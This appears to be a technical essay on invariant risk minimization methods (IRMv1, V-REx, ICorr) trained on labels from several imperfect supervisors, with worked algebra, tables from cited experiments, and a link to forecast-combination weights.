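On a scale with a top and a bottom, errors cannot average zero at the ends. An essay that deserves 10 out of 10 can only lose marks through an examiner's mistake. Binary labels have nothing but ends, so every mistake about a correct answer pulls the average label down, and every mistake about an incorrect answer pulls it up. Let $\alpha_e$ be the share of correct answers that supervisor $e$ marks as incorrect, and $\beta_e$ the share of incorrect answers that $e$ marks as correct. Then

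$$\mathbb{E}[Y_e \mid T = +1] = 1 - 2\alpha_e, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Y_e \mid T = -1] = -1 + 2\beta_e$$

The truth passes if and only if all supervisors have the same $\alpha_e$ and the same $\beta_e$. This is the *equal-error-rates condition*.

Requiring the average label, given the truth, to be the same for every supervisor is a demanding condition. Suppose supervisor C is right 90% of the time and supervisor D 70% of the time, and each is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers. If labels are +1 for correct and -1 for incorrect, C's average label is 0.8 for correct answers and -0.8 for incorrect ones, while D's averages are 0.4 and -0.4. The truth fails the condition by a wide margin just because C is more accurate than D.

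If the two classes are unequal in size, no representation passes, not even one that treats all answers alike. As the previous section showed, a representation can pass only if the supervisors' overall average labels are equal. With symmetric errors, $\mathbb{E}[Y_e \mid T] = a_e T$, where $a_e$ is the supervisor's correlation with the truth, 0.8 for C and 0.4 for D. The overall average label is then $a_e\, \mathbb{E}[T]$. If 70% of the answers are correct, $\mathbb{E}[T]$ is 0.4, so C's labels average 0.32 and D's average 0.16.

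With equal classes, something can pass, but it may be worse than useless. If C and D make their mistakes purely at random, the average label given any features is $a_e\, \mathbb{E}[T \mid \Phi]$. The two supervisors agree only where $\mathbb{E}[T \mid \Phi]$ is zero, which means that the features carry no information about the truth. If D's mistakes instead come partly from a preference for long answers, the result can be stranger. Suppose that the four kinds of answer are equally common and get these average labels:

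| Answer | C (90% right) | D (70% right) | C minus D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Correct, short | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Incorrect, long | -0.8 | 0 | -0.8 |
| Incorrect, short | -0.8 | -0.8 | 0 |

Sorting answers by correctness fails because the supervisors' average disagreement is 0.4 on correct answers and -0.4 on incorrect ones. The most detailed grouping that passes combines the two middle rows, correct short answers and incorrect long ones, whose disagreements cancel. IRM, solved exactly, therefore predicts 0.8 for correct long answers, -0.8 for incorrect short ones and 0 for the rest. These are the average labels of D, the worse supervisor, so the invariant student copies D and doesn't classify half of the answers as either correct or incorrect. Pooled training would average the two supervisors' columns and predict 0.8, 0.4, -0.4 and -0.8, which have the right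 sign in all four rows.

Unequal noise in the inputs is a separate problem and needs a different remedy. *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) used a small artificial task with one stable and one misleading feature, and added a different amount of noise to the features in each environment. With a very large penalty weight, IRMv1 predicted 0 for every input. Replacing its penalty with one on differences between environments in how strongly the predictions vary with the labels recovered the best invariant predictor, because noise that is independent of the label does not alter that relation. Noise in the labels does alter it, so if C and D err at random, the relation between any prediction and the label is twice as strong for C as for D, and the new penalty would reject the truth as well.

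A looser comparison would accept C and D. Makantasis and colleagues compared only the signs of the correlations in their work on players' arousal ratings. By that standard, the truth passes for any group of supervisors who are all better than chance. So does a preference for long answers if most supervisors have it, however strong it is in each. Leaving out unusual participants, as they did, could also remove the one supervisor who does not share a common bias. They assumed that the ground truth lies in whatever stays the same across participants, but self-reported feelings have no gold labels to test this against.

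### Experiments in which the noise is equal

Good results with IRM on noisy labels don't contradict the algebra, because the experiments usually give every environment the same noise. Colored MNIST, for example, flips 25% of the labels in each environment by design. If it flipped 10% in one and 30% in the other, the shape of the digit would fail the invariance test along with the colour.

Grunenwald and colleagues also ran their text experiments with different amounts of label noise. They raised the share of flipped training labels from zero to 25% and measured accuracy on test data in which the misleading cue pointed the wrong way. The cue came from one of three sources: words that they inserted according to the label, a biased selection of examples, or a hidden common cause of the label and the inserted words. These are the accuracies with their standard penalty weight, averaged over two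 strengths of the cue:

| Source of the cue, dataset | Pooled, no noise | Pooled, 25% noise | IRM, no noise | IRM, 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, news articles | 80.7% | 30.9% | 73.3% | 80.5% |
| Label, book reviews | 41.2% | 6.1% | 67.6% | 67.2% |
| Label, film plots | 51.6% | 7.5% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| Selection, news articles | 75.4% | 36.6% | 83.1% | 77.9% |
| Selection, book reviews | 55.5% | 27.3% | 71.1% | 67.3% |
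| Selection, film plots | 54.2% | 12.6% | 70.7% | 68.5% |
| Common cause, news articles | 87.5% | 78.4% | 82.9% | 76.1% |
| Common cause, book reviews | 78.4% | 73.8% | 73.7% | 71.0% |
| Common cause, film plots | 81.3% | 78.6% | 77.9% | 74.8% |

For the first two sources, label noise ruined pooled training but barely affected IRM. Flipping labels weakens the link between the text and the label, so a student that minimizes the pooled loss relies more on the cue. IRM rejects the cue because the cue's strength varies, even when it predicts better than the text. With a hidden common cause, pooled training did better than IRM at every noise rate in these runs, although IRM had done better in the main experiments.

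The label noise was the same in both environments. For the cue that depended on the label, the team ensured this by flipping labels across the whole training set before dividing it in two. They also used a single noise rate, 25%, in another experiment, on guessing people's professions from short biographies. The cue there was gender, which matched the typical gender of the profession in 99% of the biographies in one environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test data. IRM raised the average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43% to 79%. These results are good evidence that invariance training can tolerate poor supervisors when all are equally poor, but they don't show whether it can tolerate a mixture of good and poor ones.

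Earlier work leaves the same gap. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) added increasing label noise to the training environments of Colored MNIST, and found that IRM and V-REx, which penalizes differences in risk between environments, held up better than methods based on pooled training. It reports results as a function of a single noise level, so the environments probably all had the same level. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020) studied toxic comments and added no noise because such labels are already noisy. It considered this natural noise unlikely to be uniform, which could make the stable relation between a comment and its toxicity harder for IRM to find.

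### Measuring two error rates for each supervisor

A developer can test the equal-error-rates condition before training. They collect gold labels for a random sample of the training inputs, have every supervisor label the same inputs, and count each supervisor's mistakes separately for correct and incorrect answers. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes annotators by their sensitivity, $1 - \alpha_e$, and specificity, $1 - \beta_e$, and found that both varied with the annotators' demographic group. This suggests that equal rates are not a safe default assumption for people.

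Here is what the table might look like for three supervisors and 400 gold labels, half of them for correct answers:

| Supervisor | Correct answers marked incorrect | Incorrect answers marked correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 200 (10%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 80% |
| 2 | 24 of 200 (12%) | 56 of 200 (28%) | 80% |
| 3 | 60 of 200 (30%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80% |

All three supervisors are equally accurate, but supervisor 3 is strict and the other two are lenient, a difference that comparing accuracy alone would not reveal. For correct answers, the average label is 0.8 from supervisor 1 and 0.4 from supervisor 3, the same gap as between C and D.

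Small differences in the table may be due to chance. An error rate $p$ measured on $n$ answers has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard errors for supervisors 1 and 2 on correct answers are 2.1 and 2.3 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2.1^2 + 2.3^2}$, or about 3.1 points. The observed difference of 2 points is less than one standard error. The difference of 20 points between supervisors 1 and 3 is more than five times its standard error of 3.9 points, so it is almost certainly real.

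Not finding a difference doesn't show that the error rates are equal. For supervisors 1 and 2, the 95% confidence interval for the difference on correct answers runs from about -4 to +8 points. Because the average label moves by twice the error rate, their average labels for correct answers could still differ by 0.16. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take about 1,900 correct answers and about 4,000 incorrect ones, where error rates are higher. Fewer are needed if the supervisors tend to make the same mistakes, because shared mistakes cancel in the difference. Still, a developer with thousands of gold labels might do better to train on them. A few hundred are enough to catch a large mismatch if both classes are well represented. If only 40 of the 400 answers were incorrect, the standard error of a 30% error rate on those answers would rise from 3.2 to 7.2 points.

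Part of the test needs no gold labels. If two supervisors label the same inputs, or random samples of them, and one marks noticeably more answers as correct, the two cannot match on both error rates. For example, supervisor 1 would mark 60% of a balanced set as correct and supervisor 3 would mark 40%, a difference that a few hundred ordinary labels would reveal. This check would miss the mismatch between C and D, because both mark 50% of a balanced set as correct. Once the developer has measured a mismatch, rescaling the labels can sometimes repair it.

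Error rates also depend on the inputs. A and B pass because long and short answers are equally common, which gives each supervisor an error rate of 20% in both classes. If 80% of the answers in each class were long, B's rates would stay at 20%, but A would reject only 14% of the correct answers and accept 26% of the incorrect ones. The truth would then fail, even though both supervisors would still be right 80% of the time. Venkatesh and colleagues describe a related effect they call gating, where the inputs determine how much of the labellers' disagreement appears in the data. The gold labels should therefore come from the same pool of inputs as the training data, and a developer who changes the pool has to measure the error rates again.

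## Choosing a penalty and computing what the student will predict

A developer who knows the supervisors' labelling functions can calculate how an invariance penalty will affect the student's predictions. The calculation is exact if all supervisors label the same inputs (or random samples of them), the loss is squared error, the student can represent any function of the input, labels are unlimited, and the penalty weight is very large. The student then predicts a weighted combination of the supervisors' labelling functions, in which some weights can be negative.

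### What IRMv1 returns

Write $f$ for the student's prediction. The IRMv1 gradient for supervisor $e$ is $2\,\mathbb{E}[f(f - Y_e)]$. A very large penalty weight rules out every student with a nonzero gradient. Since $f$ depends only on the input, we can replace the label $Y_e$ with its average $y_e$, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[f(f - y_e)] = 0, \quad \text{or} \quad \mathbb{E}[f^2] = \mathbb{E}[f y_e], \quad \text{for every } e$$

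The supervisors share their inputs, so $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ is the same number for all of them. Subtracting the equation for one supervisor from the equation for another gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f\,(y_e - y_{e'})] = 0$$

The student's predictions must therefore be uncorrelated with every difference between supervisors, in the sense that the average product is zero.

Many students may satisfy these equations, and IRMv1 chooses the one with the lowest total risk. Under the constraint, the risk for supervisor $e$ is

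$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y_e^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[f y_e] + \mathbb{E}[f^2] = \mathbb{E}[Y_e^2] - \mathbb{E}[f^2]$$

The lowest risk thus belongs to the student whose predictions have the largest mean square. To see how large it can be, take any combination $c = \sum_e w_e y_e$ whose weights sum to one. Adding up the constraints with these weights gives $\mathbb{E}[fc] = \mathbb{E}[f^2]$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[(c - f)^2] = \mathbb{E}[c^2] - \mathbb{E}[f^2]$$

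The left side cannot be negative, so the student's mean square cannot exceed that of any such combination. Let $p$ be the combination with the smallest mean square. The student can match it only by being equal to it. And $p$ does satisfy the constraint, because at the minimum a small step towards or away from any supervisor leaves the mean square unchanged to first order, which means $\mathbb{E}[p(y_e - p)] = 0$. The result is

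$$f^* = \sum_e w_e y_e, \quad \text{where } w \text{ minimizes } \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_e w_e y_e\Big)^2\Big] \text{ subject to } \sum_e w_e = 1$$

Geometrically, we can treat each labelling function as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between the functions. The origin is the student that always predicts 0. Two supervisors determine a line, and three usually determine a plane. Pooled training ends at the average of the supervisors, while IRMv1 ends at the point closest to the origin on that line or plane. This point can lie outside the segment or triangle formed by the supervisors, in which case at least one supervisor has a negative weight.

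### An example with two biased supervisors

Suppose that $T$ is the truth and $b$ is a bias feature, +1 for long answers and -1 for short ones. Each is equally likely to be +1 or -1, independently of the other. Two supervisors have the labelling functions

$$y_1 = 0.3T + 0.5b, \qquad y_2 = 0.3T + 0.7b$$

Both supervisors are right 65% of the time, but their labels match the answer's length $b$ more often than its correctness $T$, in 75% of cases for supervisor 1 and 85% for supervisor 2. If supervisor 1 has weight $w$ and supervisor 2 has weight $1 - w$, the combined prediction is $0.3T + (0.7 - 0.2w)b$. Its mean square is $0.09 + (0.7 - 0.2w)^2$, which is smallest at $w = 3.5$. The weights are then 3.5 and -2.5, the length term is zero, and the student predicts $0.3T$.

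| Answer | Supervisor 1 | Supervisor 2 | Pooled training | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Correct, short | -0.2 | -0.4 | -0.3 | 0.3 |
| Incorrect, long | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | -0.3 |
| Incorrect, short | -0.8 | -1.0 | -0.9 | -0.3 |

The sign of the pooled prediction follows length and is right for half of the answers. The sign of the IRMv1 prediction is right for all of them, although neither supervisor comes close to that. IRMv1 removes the preference for length by starting at supervisor 1 and moving away from supervisor 2 by 2.5 times the gap between them, which requires a negative weight on supervisor 2. Worst-group training, which minimizes the highest of the supervisors' risks, allows no negative weights here and would stop at supervisor 1.

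In this example, the student also satisfies the full definition of an invariant predictor, because the supervisors' disagreement averages zero among correct answers and among incorrect ones. IRMv1 does not guarantee that a student will satisfy this definition. Suppose one supervisor gives four equally common inputs the average labels 0.8, 0.2, -0.2 and -0.8, and another gives them 0.9, -0.2, 0.2 and -0.9. The differences are uncorrelated with the first supervisor's labels, so the IRMv1 student copies the first supervisor, even though the two supervisors disagree about every input. Exact IRM would have to group the first input with the last and the second with the third, so it would predict 0 for all four.

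The zero predictor, $f = 0$, always satisfies the IRMv1 constraint because it makes every gradient zero. Arjovsky and colleagues rely on the risk term to reject it. That works unless the line or plane through the supervisors passes through the origin, in which case no better predictor is available. This happens with supervisors C and D from the previous section if all their mistakes are random, because $-1 \times 0.8T + 2 \times 0.4T = 0$.

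### Equalizing risks or correlations instead

V-REx, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced, adds the variance of the risks to the total risk:

$$\min_f \ \sum_e R^e(f) + \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(f)\big)$$

A very large $\lambda$ makes the risks equal. For labels of +1 and -1, $Y_e^2$ is always 1, so $R^e(f) = 1 + \mathbb{E}[f^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[f y_e]$. Only the last term depends on the supervisor, so the risks are equal exactly when $\mathbb{E}[f(y_e - y_{e'})] = 0$, as under IRMv1. When this holds, $\mathbb{E}[f y_e] = \mathbb{E}[fp]$, because $p$ is a combination of the $y_e$ with weights that sum to one. Each risk is then $1 - \mathbb{E}[p^2] + \mathbb{E}[(f - p)^2]$, which is lowest at $f = p$, so V-REx has the same limit as IRMv1.

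ICorr, the penalty from Jin and colleagues that the previous section described, replaces the variance of the risks with the variance of

$$\rho_e = \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])\,Y_e\big]$$

In ICorr, $\rho_e$ is called the correlation between prediction and label, although it is strictly a covariance. If every labelling function has mean zero, $\rho_e$ equals $\mathbb{E}[f y_e]$, so ICorr imposes the same condition and produces the same student.

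The three methods give different results when the labels don't meet these requirements. Suppose supervisor 1 in the example is also slightly lenient and marks 55% of answers as correct, so that $y_1 = 0.3T + 0.5b + 0.1$. IRMv1 and V-REx then return $0.3T + 0.14b + 0.28$, which is positive for long incorrect answers. ICorr is unaffected by a constant difference between supervisors and returns $0.3T + 0.05$, which has the right sign for every answer.

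V-REx has a particular problem with numerical labels. If two supervisors' scores contain equal amounts of random noise, their average is equally far from both, so pooled training already equalizes the risks and V-REx leaves the bias in place. If one supervisor is noisier, the student can equalize the risks only by fitting more of that supervisor's peculiarities. In linear tests with numerical labels, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* found that V-REx performed poorly when label noise varied between environments. It attributed this to V-REx being unable to distinguish a badly fitted environment from a noisy one. IRMv1 and ICorr do not have this problem when the supervisors label the same inputs, because their penalties do not contain $\mathbb{E}[Y_e^2]$.

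For labels of +1 and -1, V-REx and ICorr are easier to optimize than IRMv1. The ICorr penalty is always a sum of squares of quantities that are linear in $f$, and the V-REx penalty is too when the inputs are shared, so the objective has a single minimum. The IRMv1 penalty contains $f^2$ inside the square. If the student can use only $T$ and $b$, exactly two students have zero penalty, $0$ and $0.3T$, and every path between them passes through students with a positive penalty. With a large $\lambda$, training that starts near zero can get stuck there. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that IRMv1 is sensitive to its starting point for this reason.

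*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) reaches a related conclusion by expanding each penalty in powers of the student's reliance on a feature. Most of the higher-power terms in V-REx come from differences between environments in the feature's mean square, so they vanish when the supervisors share inputs, but the higher-power terms in IRMv1 remain. Wang and colleagues predict that increasing the V-REx penalty will gradually reduce the student's reliance on a misleading feature, while IRMv1 may behave erratically and drop features suddenly at high strengths. Their experiments with small networks largely confirmed these predictions.

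### Logistic loss

Classifiers usually train with logistic loss rather than squared error. For labels of +1 and -1, the loss separates into a part that depends only on the prediction and a part that is linear in the label:

$$\log(1 + e^{-Yf}) = \log\left(2\cosh\tfrac{f}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2} Y f$$

The expected value of the first part is the same for all supervisors who share inputs. Equal risks therefore require $\mathbb{E}[f(y_e - y_{e'})] = 0$ again. The IRMv1 constraint becomes

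$$\mathbb{E}\left[f \tanh\tfrac{f}{2}\right] = \mathbb{E}[f y_e] \quad \text{for every } e$$

Its left side does not depend on the supervisor either, so subtraction gives the same condition.

Here $f$ is the log-odds of the label +1, and $\tanh(f/2)$ is the average label that the student predicts. This average is again a combination of the labelling functions with weights that sum to one, but the weights now maximize the entropy of the predicted label instead of minimizing the mean square. In the example with two biased supervisors, both criteria give $0.3T$.

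### Failures that need different inputs

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found a case in which IRMv1 relies more on a misleading feature than pooled training does. They reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs, the digit's shape $X_1$ and its colour $X_2$, each +1 or -1. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. Colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

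Pooled training returns roughly $0.69X_1 + 0.25X_2$. The best invariant predictor is $0.8X_1$, but IRMv1 with a very large penalty returns $0.625X_1 + 0.33X_2$. To see where this comes from, write the student as $tX_1 + sX_2$ and let $k_e$ be the correlation between colour and label, 0.6 in one training environment and 0.5 in the other. The constraint is

$$t^2 + s^2 + 1.6\,ts\,k_e = 0.8t + s\,k_e$$

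This condition must hold for both values of $k_e$, so the terms that contain $k_e$ must cancel, which requires $s(1.6t - 1) = 0$. The student can satisfy this by ignoring colour ($s = 0$) or by setting $t = 0.625$, which lets it use colour without any penalty. The second solution has lower training risk, so IRMv1 selects it. Adding training environments does not help if colour agrees with the label in more than 72% of the images in each. Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure with logistic loss. When they trained neural networks on actual coloured digits in their standard setup, IRMv1 did about as badly as pooled training.

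The term $1.6\,ts\,k_e$ comes from $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$, which varies because shape and colour agree more often in one environment than in the other. When the supervisors all label the same inputs, $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ is the same for each of them, so it cannot cancel a difference in their labels, and this particular failure cannot occur.

The noisy-input task of Jin and colleagues, from the previous section, is a version of this test. These are the test losses (half the squared error) with and without noise in the training inputs, when colour agrees with the label 10% of the time and the test inputs have no noise:

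| Training inputs | Pooled training | IRMv1 | V-REx | ICorr | Best invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Different noise in each environment | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

A student that always predicts 0 gets a loss of 0.50. The noise gives the same student a different $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ in each environment, which affects both the IRMv1 gradient and the risk. A very large IRMv1 or V-REx penalty therefore rules out the predictor that uses only shape. ICorr allows it because $\rho_e$ does not contain $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$. ICorr's advantage also depends on inputs differing between environments. It would matter for supervisors with separate fields, but under shared inputs or random assignment the noise would be the same for every supervisor.

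### When the penalty is too strong

A very large penalty simplifies the algebra but is risky in practice, even with shared inputs. If we add a third supervisor to the example, with $y_3 = 0.31T + 0.6b$, its correlation with the truth is 0.31, while that of the others is 0.3. The three points no longer lie on one line, so they determine the whole plane of combinations of $T$ and $b$. That plane contains the origin, so the 0.01 difference is enough to make the limit the zero predictor, which contains none of the truth.

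A moderate penalty avoids this. With V-REx and $m$ supervisors, the student's weight on a feature in this example is

$$\frac{\bar{c}}{1 + 4\lambda V/m}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average of the supervisors' correlations with the feature and $V$ is their variance. For length, $V$ is 300 times as large as for the truth, so the weight on length shrinks much sooner:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Weight on the truth | Weight on length |
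|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.303 | 0.600 |
| 100 | 0.302 | 0.318 |
| 1,000 | 0.295 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.234 | 0.007 |
| 100,000 | 0.077 | 0.001 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 |

Once $\lambda$ is slightly above 100, the student puts more weight on the truth than on length, so it judges answers by correctness. By the time $\lambda$ reaches 100,000, the student has lost three quarters of its weight on the truth. Kamath and colleagues saw the same fragility in a version of their test with three environments, where changing the probabilities by at most 0.005 turned the strict IRMv1 solution into the zero predictor. They knew of no principled way to choose $\lambda$, and the choice is harder without gold labels.

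Small samples narrow the useful range of penalties. With 256 labels per supervisor, chance moves each measured correlation with the truth by about 0.06, six times the difference that caused failure above. With 8,192 labels, the typical error is 0.01. Wang and colleagues compared these two sample sizes and found that increasing the penalty damaged the stable features earlier with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192.

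Grunenwald and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on film reviews. They replaced some actors' names with Morgan Freeman, mostly in positive reviews, or Adam Sandler, mostly in negative ones. The name matched the review every time in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other. They tested each student on unaltered reviews, reviews with a matching name and reviews with a misleading name. The last two columns show how many percentage points less accurate the student was on reviews with a misleading name than on unaltered reviews.

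| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Overall accuracy | Loss on negative reviews | Loss on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | -0.1 |
| 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | -5.1 |

A mild penalty reduced the student's reliance on names without lowering accuracy. The strongest penalty lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and it reversed the student's response to names in positive reviews instead of teaching the student to ignore them. The negative number in the last row means that a misleading name now raised accuracy on those reviews. Averaging the two columns hides this reversal, giving a loss of only 4.9 points.

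The best weight also varied widely between tasks. Grunenwald and colleagues used 100 for their artificial cues and 1,000 for the biographies. Even near a good value, a small change could matter. Raising $\lambda$ from 100 to 125 reduced test accuracy from 79.7% to 61.2% on news articles with a biased selection of examples and 20% label noise, but it made little difference in most other settings.

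Adding supervisors can have the same effect as strengthening the penalty. Each new supervisor allows more combinations, so the smallest mean square can only fall or stay the same. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, prove a similar result for methods that match features across environments separately for each label. When the match is exact, adding environments cannot increase the information that the best representation retains about the label. In their experiments with a fixed training budget, test accuracy rose and then fell as the number of environments increased.

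A student that memorizes its training labels can make the penalty zero. Suppose two supervisors each label every input once, and the student learns to output the average of the two labels. Where they agree, $f$ equals both labels, and where they disagree, $f$ is 0. Either way, $f(f - Y_e) = 0$, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero whatever the supervisors' biases are. In the example with two biased supervisors, the memorizing student's training risk would be 0.28 per supervisor, compared with 0.91 for $0.3T$, so training would favour memorization. Under random assignment, the student can copy the only label each input has. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided much of this danger by training only a linear final layer on a fixed language model, and they caution that larger trainable models may satisfy the penalty without becoming more robust.

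One remedy is to show the student each input only once, so that it cannot memorize a label before the penalty is computed on that input. Squaring the gradient from a single small batch to estimate the penalty adds the batch's sampling noise to the result. Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the gradients from two separate batches, which gives the right value on average.

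## Which supervisor errors are removed, which are kept, and how many supervisors it takes

With a very strong penalty, IRMv1 returns the combination of the supervisors' labelling functions that has the smallest mean square, subject to the weights summing to one. Five small examples, each with two supervisors labelling the same inputs, show how this affects different kinds of error. The features $T$, $b$, $b_1$, $b_2$, $u$ and $v$ are each +1 or -1 with equal probability. They are independent, except that in the last example the truth $T$ depends on $u$ and $v$, with $\mathbb{E}[T \mid u, v] = 0.2u + 0.6v$.

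| Example | Labelling functions | Supervisor accuracy | Pooled training | Invariant training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal shared bias | $0.3T + 0.5b$ and $0.3T + 0.7b$ | 65%, 65% | 50% | 100% |
| Equal shared bias | $0.3T + 0.5b$ twice | 65%, 65% | 50% | 50% |
| Separate biases | $0.4T + 0.5b_1$ and $0.4T + 0.5b_2$ | 70%, 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Unequal accuracy | $0.6T + 0.2b$ and $0.2T + 0.2b$ | 80%, 60% | 100% | 50% |
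| Unequal knowledge | $0.2u + 0.6v$ and $0.2u$ | 70%, 52% | 80% | 60% |

A supervisor's accuracy is the share of its labels that match the truth. A student's accuracy is the share of inputs on which its prediction has the same sign as the truth. The invariant students in the table satisfy the full definition of an invariant predictor, so these results do not depend on the simplifications in IRMv1.

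### Biases that the supervisors share

In the previous section's example of an unequal shared bias, both supervisors favour long answers, and invariant training removes that preference.

If the bias is equally strong in both supervisors, their labelling functions are identical. Every combination of them is $0.3T + 0.5b$, so a student that copies them incurs no penalty and judges answers by length. Adding more supervisors with the same preference would change nothing. The same problem arises when a student learns to predict what its supervisors jointly believe, whether or not it is true. This may be common, since language models often make the same mistakes. Li and Cai cite work in which correlated errors reduced a panel of nine model judges to two effective votes.

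Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, found a matching result for environments in general. If the average label for each input is the same in every environment, IRM and pooled training learn the same predictor given unlimited data. With limited data, they need similar numbers of examples, and neither is clearly better.

### Biases that belong to one supervisor

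Now suppose one supervisor favours long answers ($b_1$) and the other favours a confident tone ($b_2$). The mean square of a combination with weights $w$ and $1 - w$ is

$$0.16 + 0.25\left(w^2 + (1-w)^2\right)$$

This is smallest at $w = 0.5$, so the invariant student predicts $0.4T + 0.25b_1 + 0.25b_2$, as the pooled student does. It is wrong only when both biases disagree with the truth, which happens for a quarter of the inputs. Adding more supervisors, each with its own bias, helps both methods equally. Accuracy rises to 87.5% with three supervisors and 97% with five.

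Invariant training does better than pooled training if the supervisors' separate biases differ in strength. For the supervisors $0.4T + 0.6b_1$ and $0.4T + 0.3b_2$, pooled training gives $0.4T + 0.3b_1 + 0.15b_2$, which again has the wrong sign on a quarter of the inputs. Invariant training weights the more biased supervisor by 0.2 and the other by 0.8. The bias terms then total at most 0.36, less than the 0.4 on the truth, so every prediction has the right sign.

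### Differences in accuracy and knowledge

The last two examples in the table are troubling. In the example with unequal accuracy, both supervisors have the same mild preference for long answers, but one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Their difference is $0.4T$. The student's predictions must be uncorrelated with this difference, so they lose the truth $T$ and keep only the bias $b$. The weights are -0.5 on the better supervisor and 1.5 on the worse one, which gives a prediction of $0.2b$. With pooled training, the student predicts $0.4T + 0.2b$ and is always right.

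In the example with unequal knowledge, neither supervisor is biased. Both are calibrated, meaning that each one's average label is the best estimate of the truth given what it knows. The first knows $u$ and $v$ and the second knows only $u$, like one reviewer who has read both the code and the test results and another who has read only the code. Their average labels differ by $0.6v$, so the student must ignore $v$. It learns $0.2u$, the labelling function of the less informed supervisor, and is right 60% of the time. The pooled student predicts $0.2u + 0.3v$, which has the sign of $v$, and is right 80% of the time.

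Invariance training therefore removes whatever varies between supervisors, whether it is error or knowledge, and we cannot tell which it is from the labels. If we exchange the roles of $T$ and $b$ in the example with unequal accuracy, the labelling functions become $0.2T + 0.6b$ and $0.2T + 0.2b$, and the distribution of inputs and labels stays the same. But now the invariant student is always right and the pooled student is right half the time. No method that uses only the inputs and the labels can do well in both cases.

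Li and Cai prove a similar result for the choice of weights. They construct two possible truths that fit the same labels from two supervisors. The best weights for training the student are 5/8 and 3/8 under one truth and the reverse under the other.

Real supervisors are likely to differ in accuracy and bias at once. Suppose their correlations with the truth are $a_1$ and $a_2$ and their correlations with the bias feature are $c_1$ and $c_2$. The student's prediction must be uncorrelated with the difference $(a_2 - a_1)T + (c_2 - c_1)b$, which leaves

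$$f = k\left[(c_2 - c_1)\,T - (a_2 - a_1)\,b\right], \qquad k = \frac{a_1 c_2 - a_2 c_1}{(a_2 - a_1)^2 + (c_2 - c_1)^2}$$

The truth outweighs the bias only if the supervisors differ more in bias than in their correlation with the truth. This condition is not sufficient, because the student's weight on the truth can be negative. For example, the supervisors $0.1T + 0.3b$ and $0.3T + 0.6b$ are right 55% and 65% of the time. To reduce the bias, the student subtracts part of the second supervisor's labels. That supervisor has twice the bias of the first but three times the correlation with the truth, so the weight on the truth reaches zero before the weight on the bias does. The student ends at about $-0.07T + 0.05b$ and is wrong about every answer. Pooled training would be right half the time, and a student that met the full definition of invariance would predict 0 for everything.

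### The link to combining forecasts

Under two conditions, invariance training reproduces a method that economists have used since 1969. The conditions are that all supervisors have the same correlation $a$ with the truth and that their errors are uncorrelated with the truth. Each labelling function is then $y_e = aT + r_e$ with $\mathbb{E}[r_e T] = 0$. Because the weights sum to one, the truth contributes the same amount to every combination:

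$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_e w_e y_e\Big)^2\Big] = a^2 + \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_e w_e r_e\Big)^2\Big]$$

Minimizing the mean square of the labels is the same as minimizing the mean square of the combined error. If the errors average zero, this is the *minimum-variance combination* of forecasts. As Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) recount in their review *Forecast combinations*, Bates and Granger derived it for pairs of forecasts in 1969, and Newbold and Granger extended it to larger sets in 1974. With $\Sigma$ the matrix of covariances between the errors and $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones, the weights are

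$$w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

For two forecasts with error spreads $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and error correlation $\rho$, the first weight is

$$w_1 = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

The weight on the worse forecast is negative whenever $\rho$ exceeds $\sigma_2/\sigma_1$. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, explain why a negative weight can make sense. Two forecasts with highly correlated errors tend to be too high together or too low together. The truth then probably lies outside their range, on the side of the better forecast, and the gap between the forecasts indicates how far outside. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the weight on the worse forecast is $-\sigma_2/(\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)$. In the example with an unequal shared bias, the spreads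 are 0.7 and 0.5, which gives the weight of -2.5 from the previous section.

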